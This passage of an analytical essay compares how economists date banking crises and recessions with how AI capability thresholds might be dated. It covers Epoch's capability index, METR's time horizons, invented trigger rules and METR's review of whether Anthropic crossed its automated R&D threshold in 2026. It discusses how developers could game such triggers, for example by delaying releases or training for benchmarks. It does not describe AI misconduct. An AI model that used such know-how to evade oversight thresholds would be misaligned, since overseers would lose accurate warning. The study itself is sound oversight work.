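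A written rule would fix this. For example, an episode could count as borderline if the government took two measures, or if any figure reached four-fifths of its cut-off. That rule would put Credit Suisse on the list but not the American failures. It would also create another sharp cut-off, but an error there would do less harm, because the label only means that a case was close.

AI developers could keep a similar record. Anthropic's weapon-planning result of 1.97 against a preset mark of 2 would count as borderline. Publishing it as borderline would be more informative than saying only that the model stayed below the mark.

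### Events, grades and share prices

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff have tried to avoid counting policy measures by dating crises from events instead. *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises* (Chaudron and de Haan, 2014) describes the two types of crisis in their method. One begins with bank runs that lead to the closure, merger or public takeover of at least one institution. The other begins without a run, when an important institution closes, merges or needs large-scale government help, and similar failures follow.

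This definition can be applied to centuries with poor statistics, but it is broad. Taken literally, it would count the American bank failures of March 2023 as a systemic crisis, because runs closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Reinhart and Rogoff also do not specify what makes an institution important.

In a 2017 study, Christina and David Romer graded financial distress on a scale from 0 to 15 instead of asking whether or not a crisis had occurred. The grades range from minor disruptions of credit to extreme crises and are based on the OECD's regular reports on 24 advanced economies from 1967 onwards. The OECD's economists wrote each report at the time, so they could not have been influenced by how badly the episode ended.

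Grading also preserves information that a list of crises leaves out. Laeven and Valencia put Ireland's crisis of 2008 and Tajikistan's of 2016 in the same category. Over four years, Ireland's output fell short of its earlier trend by a total of 107.7 percent of one year's GDP, while Tajikistan had no measured loss. But the Romers' scale depends on what the OECD noticed. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2018), in *Identifying Banking Crises*, point out that the OECD's reports seem to have missed Spain's crisis of 1977.

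Baron and colleagues prefer to identify crises from bank share prices. Shareholders bear a bank's losses first, so a collapse in bank shares suggests that investors expect large losses. In their data, which cover 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, a fall of at least 30 percent in an index of bank shares marks a possible crisis. This signal tends to come early. Within known crises, bank shares crashed 2.6 months before a jump in the extra interest that banks pay on their debt, and 5.4 months before a similar jump for other companies.

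Prices alone produced too many false positives, so Baron and colleagues added a second test. They added a crisis to the historical record only if they found both the fall in share prices and written evidence of bank runs or of failures affecting at least a quarter of the banking sector. They removed one only if both were absent. The combination is sensible, but it relies again on the historical judgment that share prices were supposed to replace.

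The approach found crises that other lists had missed, including one in Japan in 1922, when runs spread across the country and 15 banks suspended operations. It also showed that a crisis can do serious damage without a panic, so a definition that requires a panic would miss some serious crises. A 30 percent fall in bank shares with no panic predicts 2.7 percent lower real GDP after three years, according to MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics*.

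Share prices are available only for listed banks, so methods that rely on them exclude many poorer countries. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2020) give wider coverage as the main advantage of their approach. This advantage is considerable, since the crises they added in 2026 include those of Chad, Equatorial Guinea and São Tomé and Príncipe, which would be hard to cover using bank share prices.

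### How far the lists disagree

These differences in method produce very different lists of crises. *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova, 2010) compared four lists, including those of Reinhart and Rogoff and of Laeven and Valencia. Pairs of lists disagreed on 23 to 49.5 percent of the years in which crises began, and all four lists agreed on only 41 starting dates.

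Chaudron and de Haan compared three lists across 99 countries from 1976 to 2004, a total of 2,871 country-years. Most of those years were calm, so even careless lists would usually agree. The comparison therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

*kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Laeven and Valencia agreed with Reinhart and Rogoff on 87.4 percent of country-years, but chance alone would have produced 75.4 percent. Kappa is therefore

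(0.874 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.49.

At least one of the two lists shows a crisis in 591 country-years, but both do in only 229 of them. This is partly because Reinhart and Rogoff include crises that were not systemic. Yet kappa was only 0.54 when Chaudron and de Haan compared Laeven and Valencia's list with the systemic crises on a list by Gerard Caprio and colleagues. Kappa was 0.83 between Caprio's full list and Reinhart and Rogoff's. But Reinhart and Rogoff had used Caprio's list as a source, so that agreement is weak evidence that either list is right.

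Disagreements about length also lower these scores. Laeven and Valencia date the end of a crisis to just before output and credit both start growing for at least two years, and they cap every crisis at five years. Reinhart and Rogoff date the American savings and loan crisis from 1984 to 1991, Caprio dates it from 1988 to 1991, and Laeven and Valencia date it only through 1988.

Some disagreements between lists come from mistakes. Reinhart and Rogoff list a German crisis in 1977 that three other lists omit. Baron, Verner and Xiong removed it in *Banking Crises Without Panics* (2020) after finding only a small fall in bank shares and no other sign of a crisis. Laeven and Valencia's 2026 paper dates the start of Angola's crisis to 2015 in one table and 2016 in another, and its dates for Ghana and the Republic of Congo also conflict.

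To judge between the lists of crisis dates, Chaudron and de Haan examined bank failures in four crises whose dates are heavily disputed. They looked for years in which failed banks held more than 10 percent of the banking sector's assets or had losses above 10 percent of the sector's equity. They concluded that Laeven and Valencia's dates were the most accurate. Four cases are a small sample, but the test uses evidence other than a count of policy measures.

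### When the response defines the crisis

The most serious objection to Laeven and Valencia's method is that it partly defines a crisis by the government's response. A government that quickly stops a run from spreading may never need three measures, in which case the episode stays off the list. Laeven and Valencia write that early intervention kept the American runs of 2023 from becoming systemic. An early-warning signal in March 2023 would therefore count as a false alarm when scored against their list, even if the danger was real and the intervention removed it.

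Slow action instead delays the date assigned to a crisis. Spain's banks were in distress in 2008, but the crisis counted as systemic only from 2011, when restructuring costs passed the cut-off. The 2013 edition reduces this problem by giving two dates, one for the first significant distress and one for the year the episode met the full definition. The two dates differ in 11 of the 17 systemic crises of 2007–11.

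Boyd and colleagues tested whether crisis lists record government responses to banking shocks rather than the shocks themselves. In their model, a shock occurs when the banking system as a whole makes a loss, and the government may notice only later. Lending falls after a shock in the model, so they marked a shock wherever growth in real lending was in the lowest quarter, or the lowest tenth, of all observations. These shocks predicted later crisis years on all four lists. Boyd and colleagues concluded that the lists measure delayed policy responses. Their deposit-based measure gave much weaker results.

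The distinction changes what researchers conclude about policy. On three of the four lists, crises were more likely in countries with deposit insurance, which seems to support the theory that insurance encourages banks to take risks. The relationship disappeared with the lending and deposit measures, so insurance may simply make governments more likely to step in. *Banking crises and crisis dating* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Rodionova, 2019) again found that crisis indicators capture delayed government responses.

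This evidence is only suggestive. A measure that labels the lowest quarter of lending growth as shocks will flag a quarter of all observations, far too many for all of them to be crises. Lending can also fall because companies want to borrow less in a recession.

Laeven and Valencia have good reasons for keeping intervention in the definition. Direct measures of distress are often late or misleading. Banks can keep bad loans on their books at full value for years, as Japanese banks did in the 1990s, and insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money. Governments don't intervene at random, so their actions are indirect evidence of distress that statistics miss. Laeven and Valencia add that the rule relies less on subjective judgment, works across rich and poor countries, and excludes minor precautions by setting high cut-offs.

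Laeven and Valencia also checked their dates against a rule that ignores intervention and looks for falling GDP together with slowing credit growth. The two methods matched in 18 of 24 crises in advanced economies, but in only 11 of 45 in developing ones. They attribute many of the mismatches to unreliable data. That is plausible, but it also means the check is least reliable for developing economies, where the intervention criterion matters most.

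The pandemic shows why no list of crises can fully settle which episodes count. In July 2020 bank shares were 36 percent below their peak, according to Baron and colleagues, while other shares were down only 4 percent. Governments provided enormous support, and no wave of banking crises followed. The fall in bank shares may have been a false alarm, or the support may have prevented a crisis.

The intervention criterion seems justified for a worldwide history of banking crises, despite its drawbacks. It would be a poor way to date AI thresholds, because the company that chooses the response usually also judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. A company could keep a crossing off the record by doing nothing, while a cautious rival that added safeguards early would appear to have crossed first. A better record would date the evidence, the verdict and the response separately, and doing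 so would also help classify AI incidents. OpenAI's statements about Astra already give separate dates for the response and the verdict.

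## Can AI progress be measured well enough to date a change of pace?

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research depend on a change in the pace of AI progress. Dating such a change requires a measure of progress that stays comparable for years, as payroll employment does for recessions. Single benchmarks do not last long enough. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks to be distinguished. Researchers address this either by combining many benchmarks into a capability index or by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete.

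### Combining benchmarks into one score

A capability index borrows its statistics from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different exam questions. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27 percent of the time. If the discrimination is 3, the rates are 95 and 5 percent, so the question separates the two models much better.

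Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a program estimates them together by searching for the values that best reproduce the results. A question counts as difficult if only able models answer it correctly, and a model counts as able if it answers difficult questions correctly. Because many models have attempted the same questions, the program can compare two models that never took the same test.

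Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this formula to individual questions in a mathematics index. The group's broader Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method on whole benchmarks, with a score between 0 and 1 in place of the probability. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every discrimination. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

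Epoch intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. Under its formula, equal gains are equivalent in the sense that each extra point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. But this choice of unit is a convention, and it can affect whether progress meets a threshold set at double the earlier pace. For example, if successive models can handle tasks of one, two, four and then eight hours, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in hours.

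A general index is also less suitable for thresholds that concern a single field. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so the index would be a poor guide to the abilities of a model trained for virology. Epoch also publishes separate indices for a few fields, including cyber, and these are closer to what most capability thresholds describe. The general index requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and developers can inflate a score by training for the benchmarks.

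### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses a version in which software engineers made timed attempts at 228 tasks, usually about four attempts per task. METR set each task's length to the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For the 29 percent of tasks without a valid measurement, it used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure.

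METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*).

The 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so

*h* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

Substituting *h* back into the curve gives *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))). This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability, the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and *β* as the discrimination. METR takes each task's difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' results, so the horizon comes out in hours.

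A five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of human labour half the time, not that it can work alone for five hours. The model usually works much faster (METR 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80 percent reliability were about five times shorter than those at 50 percent. In the formula, this implies a *β* of about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by roughly 45 percent.

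The later version of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. The recent pace of Epoch's index, 14 points a year, is consistent with the faster figure. Five points corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index was new, so that pace would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

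The measurements for individual models are much less precise than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimates imply that the horizon was doubling every 1.9 months, which would be about twice as fast as the four-month rate. But the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at the four-month rate. Because both models attempted the same kinds of task, the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, but it is hardly precise enough to date a change of pace.

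Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide intervals to a shortage of very long tasks, for which the time a human would need is more often a guess. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem, which more data would not fix. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon, about 4 minutes, was in this range. The trend in horizons can therefore speed up or slow down even if the underlying rate of improvement stays the same.

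### Epoch AI's search for a faster trend

In April 2026 Epoch tested four measures for a change of pace since 2023: its general index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, its mathematics index, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one breakpoint, and separate lines for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and other models. The other five were smooth curves that bend upward, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

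A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For its general index, it used expanding-window validation. It first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process to the end of the data. Epoch's main score was the error over the six months after each cut-off.

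Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

Epoch does not treat its comparison as a formal statistical test, and on any one measure several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well. The result also relies partly on hindsight, because Epoch divided the models into two groups after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show that anyone could have detected the change as it happened.

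The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. Epoch AI updated the general index in September 2026 and put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line begins with OpenAI's o1-mini on 12 September 2024, but the older line runs until GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, so the two overlap for more than five months. When o1-mini appeared, the new line was already about 4.7 points above the old one, a gain that would have taken roughly nine months at the old pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says Epoch places the start of the faster trend in early 2024. A dating committee could defend either early 2024 or September 2024, depending on whether it looked for a bend in the whole series or for the first model of a new type.

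### Did the change spread beyond tasks that are easy to check?

The NBER's committee would ask whether such a change was large, lasting and widespread. The evidence is good on the first two, since the pace more than doubled and has held for nearly two years, but it is harder to establish that the acceleration was widespread.

Epoch points out that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields suitable for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The measures also overlap. Counting them as three separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of counting several recession rules separately when they all use unemployment.

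Ease of checking cannot fully explain which benchmarks show a break, because a computer also scores the answers in WeirdML V2, where Epoch found none. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's unusual conditions matter, because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained for that. If so, the change may be confined to the kinds of task that companies train on, a narrower group than tasks that are easy to check. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

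Evidence from tasks that need judgment is scarcer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), METR's latest update, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

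Newsroom America reports that recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show improvement but not its pace, because the distance between two verbal grades is unknown. Detecting a change of pace would take at least three measurements on a scale with known intervals. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

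Horizons appear much shorter in company data on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with OpenAI's and Google's findings on their own staff's tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon for the best model of September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

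The gap is so large partly because 80 percent is a demanding standard for real work. If nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks that staff assign, a model would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. The extrapolation is also Naam's target rather than a METR measurement. A short horizon can still grow quickly, so a low level is weak evidence about pace. Naam's observation that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied is more relevant, but it covers only four months at one company, and there are no comparable figures from Anthropic.

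| Measure | Can a computer check the answers? | Evidence on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Mostly | Faster with reasoning models |
| METR's time horizon | Yes | Faster with reasoning models |
| Epoch's mathematics index | Yes | Faster with reasoning models |
| WeirdML V2 | Yes | No change found, but little early data |
| Designing tests of AI | No | Better than a year ago, no measurable trend |
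| Staff tasks at OpenAI | Often not | Slower growth than extrapolations over four months |

On this evidence, the acceleration was real, but nobody has shown that it was broad. It is a little like a boom in industrial production when there are no figures for services. How much this matters depends on the threshold. Todd argues that the ability to carry out long coding tasks could start a feedback loop in AI research, so a narrow acceleration might be enough. A threshold defined by AI replacing researchers would also need evidence about AI's judgment.

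### A trigger rule with invented numbers

An index makes it possible to write a trigger rule for AI along the lines of the Sahm rule. Suppose, with all numbers invented, that the best available model normally gains 15 index points a year. The rule compares the gain over the past year with that baseline,

*ratio* = (best score today − best score a year ago) / 15,

and signals when the ratio reaches 2.

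At the end of February the best score is 227, up from 200 a year earlier. The gain of 27 points gives a ratio of 1.8, so the rule does not signal. A company has another model ready that would add 4 points. If it releases the model on 1 March, the gain becomes 31 points, the ratio rises to 2.07 and the rule signals.

Now suppose another model had raised the best score by 5 points on 10 March of the previous year. If the company waits until 20 March, the comparison starts from 205 instead of 200, and the ratio never reaches 2.

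| Invented case | Best score | Best score a year earlier | Gain | Ratio | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, before the release | 227 | 200 | 27 | 1.80 | No |
| Release on 1 March | 231 | 200 | 31 | 2.07 | Yes |
| Release on 20 March instead | 231 | 205 | 26 | 1.73 | No |

Both versions include the same models, and the company finishes the last one on the same date. If its release is delayed by 19 days, the ratio never crosses the threshold. Even with the earlier release, the ratio falls back to 1.73 on 10 March, so the signal lasts only nine days.

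Requiring the ratio to stay above 2 for three months would remove such brief signals, but it would also delay true ones. Epoch reduced the problem in its study by drawing a straight line between each record score and the next, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. This works well for retrospective dating but cannot help on the day of a decision, because the line cannot be drawn until the next record is set.

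Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. If each of the two scores could be wrong by 3 points either way and the errors were independent, the gain could be wrong by about 4.2 points. A ratio of 2.07 could then be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.35. Real estimates are no more precise. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent pace at about twice the earlier one, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3.

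In the spring of 2026, Todd warned against reading too much into one release, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's version. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other long tasks, so whether there was an acceleration at all may depend on the choice of benchmarks. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, with Anthropic perhaps catching up after lagging, and an unusually large increase in computation that the company could not repeat. One test Todd proposed was whether the next one or two major releases would also be above trend. On Epoch's index, the record-setting models of April and June 2026 were close to the existing trend line.

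### The same rule on real scores

Epoch's published scores suggest that the invented example is plausible. With the actual pace of 14 points a year as the baseline, the trailing-year ratio varied between about 0.8 and 1.4 from September 2025 to August 2026. It never came near 2, so the rule would have given no signal.

Release dates nevertheless had a clear effect. On 16 December 2025, the best score was 18.4 points higher than a year earlier. A day later, the gain was 12.4 points, only because the comparison had moved past the anniversary of OpenAI's o1, which had raised the record by 6 points. This 6-point drop is larger than the 4 points that triggers the invented rule.

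The choice of baseline has an even larger effect. Measured against the earlier trend of 6 points a year, the ratio was 1.7 when o1-mini appeared in September 2024 and 2.7 when o1 followed in December. The rule would have signalled on 17 December 2024, about three months after the first reasoning models. Progress has since stayed above twice the earlier pace, so the signal would still be on. A threshold defined as a doubling is therefore hard to interpret unless the definition specifies the baseline years.

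Three months would be a good lag compared with recession rules, but nobody could have achieved it as cleanly at the time. The 6-point baseline uses data through February 2025, and the scores are the September 2026 versions. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can change earlier scores.

The series also depends on what companies release and to whom. Epoch's September data contain no score for Mythos Preview, which had only a limited release in April. OpenAI had Astra by early August but released it in September. A rule based on public models would have dated both too late, and a company close to a trigger would have a reason to delay release. The rule should therefore use the day a company finishes a model, which only the company can report reliably.

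### One crossing to learn from

Anyone designing a trigger rule for AI has hardly any past crossings to test it on, because a developer crosses each capability threshold only once. An economy can enter recession repeatedly, but a developer that has built a model able to break into hardened systems remains able to build one.

Michaillat's rules had 15 recessions to detect. If a rule catches all 15, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its true detection rate is 78 percent, treating the recessions as independent. Epoch's data since 2023 contain one clear change of pace. A rule that catches that change also has a perfect record, but its lower bound is 2.5 percent. A designer can learn less from the 15 recessions than their number suggests, since most of the rules that Michaillat's program chose using the first five recessions missed later ones.

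Expanding-window validation does not fill this gap, because its many forecasts all concern the same series with the same break in it. Epoch's latest trend for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models, and the older trend on 10.

Several companies will cross some thresholds one after another, and researchers could treat those crossings as repeated events. If a test gave a signal for OpenAI's model, they could then try it on Anthropic's and Google's. These cases would not be independent, because the companies use similar methods and train for similar benchmarks, but they would at least show whether the test responds to different models in the same way. They would not help with thresholds for the pace of the whole field.

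A designer can also work out how a rule would behave without any past crossings. To estimate false alarms, the designer can simulate many years of progress at the normal pace, with realistic gaps between releases and errors in the scores, and count how often the rule signals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does something similar when it compares economic series with a range simulated from their history. The estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions, but outsiders can inspect those before any model is near the threshold.

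To estimate delay, one has to assume how large the acceleration is. Suppose that progress is smooth and the pace suddenly becomes *k* times the baseline. After *m* months, the trailing-year ratio is 1 + (*k* − 1)*m*/12. It reaches 2 when

*m* = 12 / (*k* − 1).

A fivefold acceleration would trigger the rule after three months, a tripling after six, and an exact doubling after a full year. The rule could detect the reasoning models within about three months only because they began with a sudden jump.

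A three-month window would detect an exact doubling of the pace in three months instead of twelve. But on Epoch's scores, the ratio of the three-month pace to the same baseline of 14 points a year was 0.13 in late July 2025 and 1.90 in late April 2026, even though Epoch finds that progress followed a straight line over this period. One slightly better model that April would have falsely signalled a doubling.

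## When did Anthropic cross its threshold for AI-accelerated research?

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold depends on the pace of AI progress doubling, and in 2026 the company's pace came so close to double that several dates for the crossing are defensible. In August Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold. In November METR found it plausible that models in use by 15 July had already crossed it, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that it had been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of progress it expected. The main estimates behind these verdicts differ by only a few percent. The verdicts differ mostly because the threshold does not clearly define the baseline, the cause or the word "expect".

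### What the threshold requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, addresses AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. The policy lists energy, robotics, weapons and AI as fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power. For now Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research, partly because it finds that field easier to assess. A company can meet the threshold in two ways.

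The replacement clause applies if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. The acceleration clause applies if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. It contains four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
2. The new rate is double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
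3. Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Let *g* be the new rate, *e* the expected rate without AI's help and *f* the fastest observed rate without it. The first two conditions then require

*g* ≥ 2 × max(*e*, *f*).

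Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computation and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold effective gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the company doubles its rate if it achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain is twice the usual gain but would raise the rate by only about 32 percent, because ln 18 / ln 9 = 1.32.

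The date of a crossing matters because other parts of the policy depend on it. If a risk report covers models past the threshold and its redactions hide important evidence, Anthropic must submit the report to an outside reviewer. The company also plans stronger measures once it crosses the threshold, including ambitious security projects and using AI to search comprehensive logs of its own development work. It has promised to delay development as needed only if it has crossed the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

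### Anthropic's case in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models in use by 15 July. One of them, which the company calls Model 2, appears to be stronger than Mythos, and Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic assessed the replacement clause with CoBench, a test in which a model must find the root cause of research problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably and estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85 percent. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Nobody in the dispute has argued that Anthropic met this clause.

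On Anthropic's own capability index, a variant of Epoch's, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. He guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it many general skills. If so, the index would be slow to show that a model is unusually good at speeding up research. But the acceleration clause refers to "aggregate capabilities", and the index is still the closest available measure of those.

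On that clause, Anthropic publicly judged that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. It said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Its clearest evaluations had saturated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, points out that Anthropic's own data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

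Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR later used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

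One reason for Anthropic's verdict was that it did not think AI had caused the unusually large jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so the jump was weak evidence of automated research. Anthropic also describes the threshold as a "potential early warning", rather than proof, of a dangerous feedback loop that produces an effective gain of between 10^3 and 10^10 within a year.

At the ninefold yearly gain in the policy's example, a thousandfold gain equals ln 1,000 / ln 9 = 3.1 years of ordinary progress, and a gain of 10^10 equals 10.5 years. The threshold requires two years of progress in one. The warning therefore comes well before the worst case, but the mildest version of the danger requires a pace only about 50% faster than the threshold.

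A central estimate that is just below two, and more likely too high than too low, supports the verdict "probably not", but it does not show that Anthropic could rule out a crossing. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI requires only that the danger be "plausible". If the same standard applied to a doubling, the company's private statement would have been enough to establish a crossing in August.

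### METR's investigation

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, and that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

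The second investigation was much larger. METR assigned staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model, as Mowshowitz notes. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. It could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

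METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
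| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

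Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is reasonable if faster AI development is itself the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

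The redacted evidence may not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Because it is redacted, critics of METR's estimate cannot argue for a different reading of it, the way critics of an NBER date can with the published statistics.

### The verdicts of November

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

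METR published its main assessment on 5 November, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models in use by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold at the time.

A day later, Cotra (2026) went further, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR and had read its public assessment alongside the policy, but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

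On 10 November Anthropic amended its S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones, so it could declare the threshold met without conceding that its August verdict was wrong. American law lets investors sue over important omissions from an S-1, which gave the company a reason to declare a crossing early.

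The table tests the possible dates against the two clauses. The judgments in it follow from the evidence above and from the arguments below.

| Candidate date | Could models replace the researchers? | Had the pace doubled? | Was AI plausibly a substantial cause? | Was a doubling expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, when the faster trend began | No | Too early to tell | Doubtful | No evidence |
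| 15 July 2026, the last day covered by the August report | No, 62.8% against a mark of 85% | Nearly, 1.97 on one indicator | Yes | Probably |
| 29 October 2026, when METR finished its work at Anthropic | Nobody claims so | Close to even odds | Yes | Yes |
| 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared it | Nobody claims so | Anthropic does not rely on this | Yes | Yes |

### How much the data can settle

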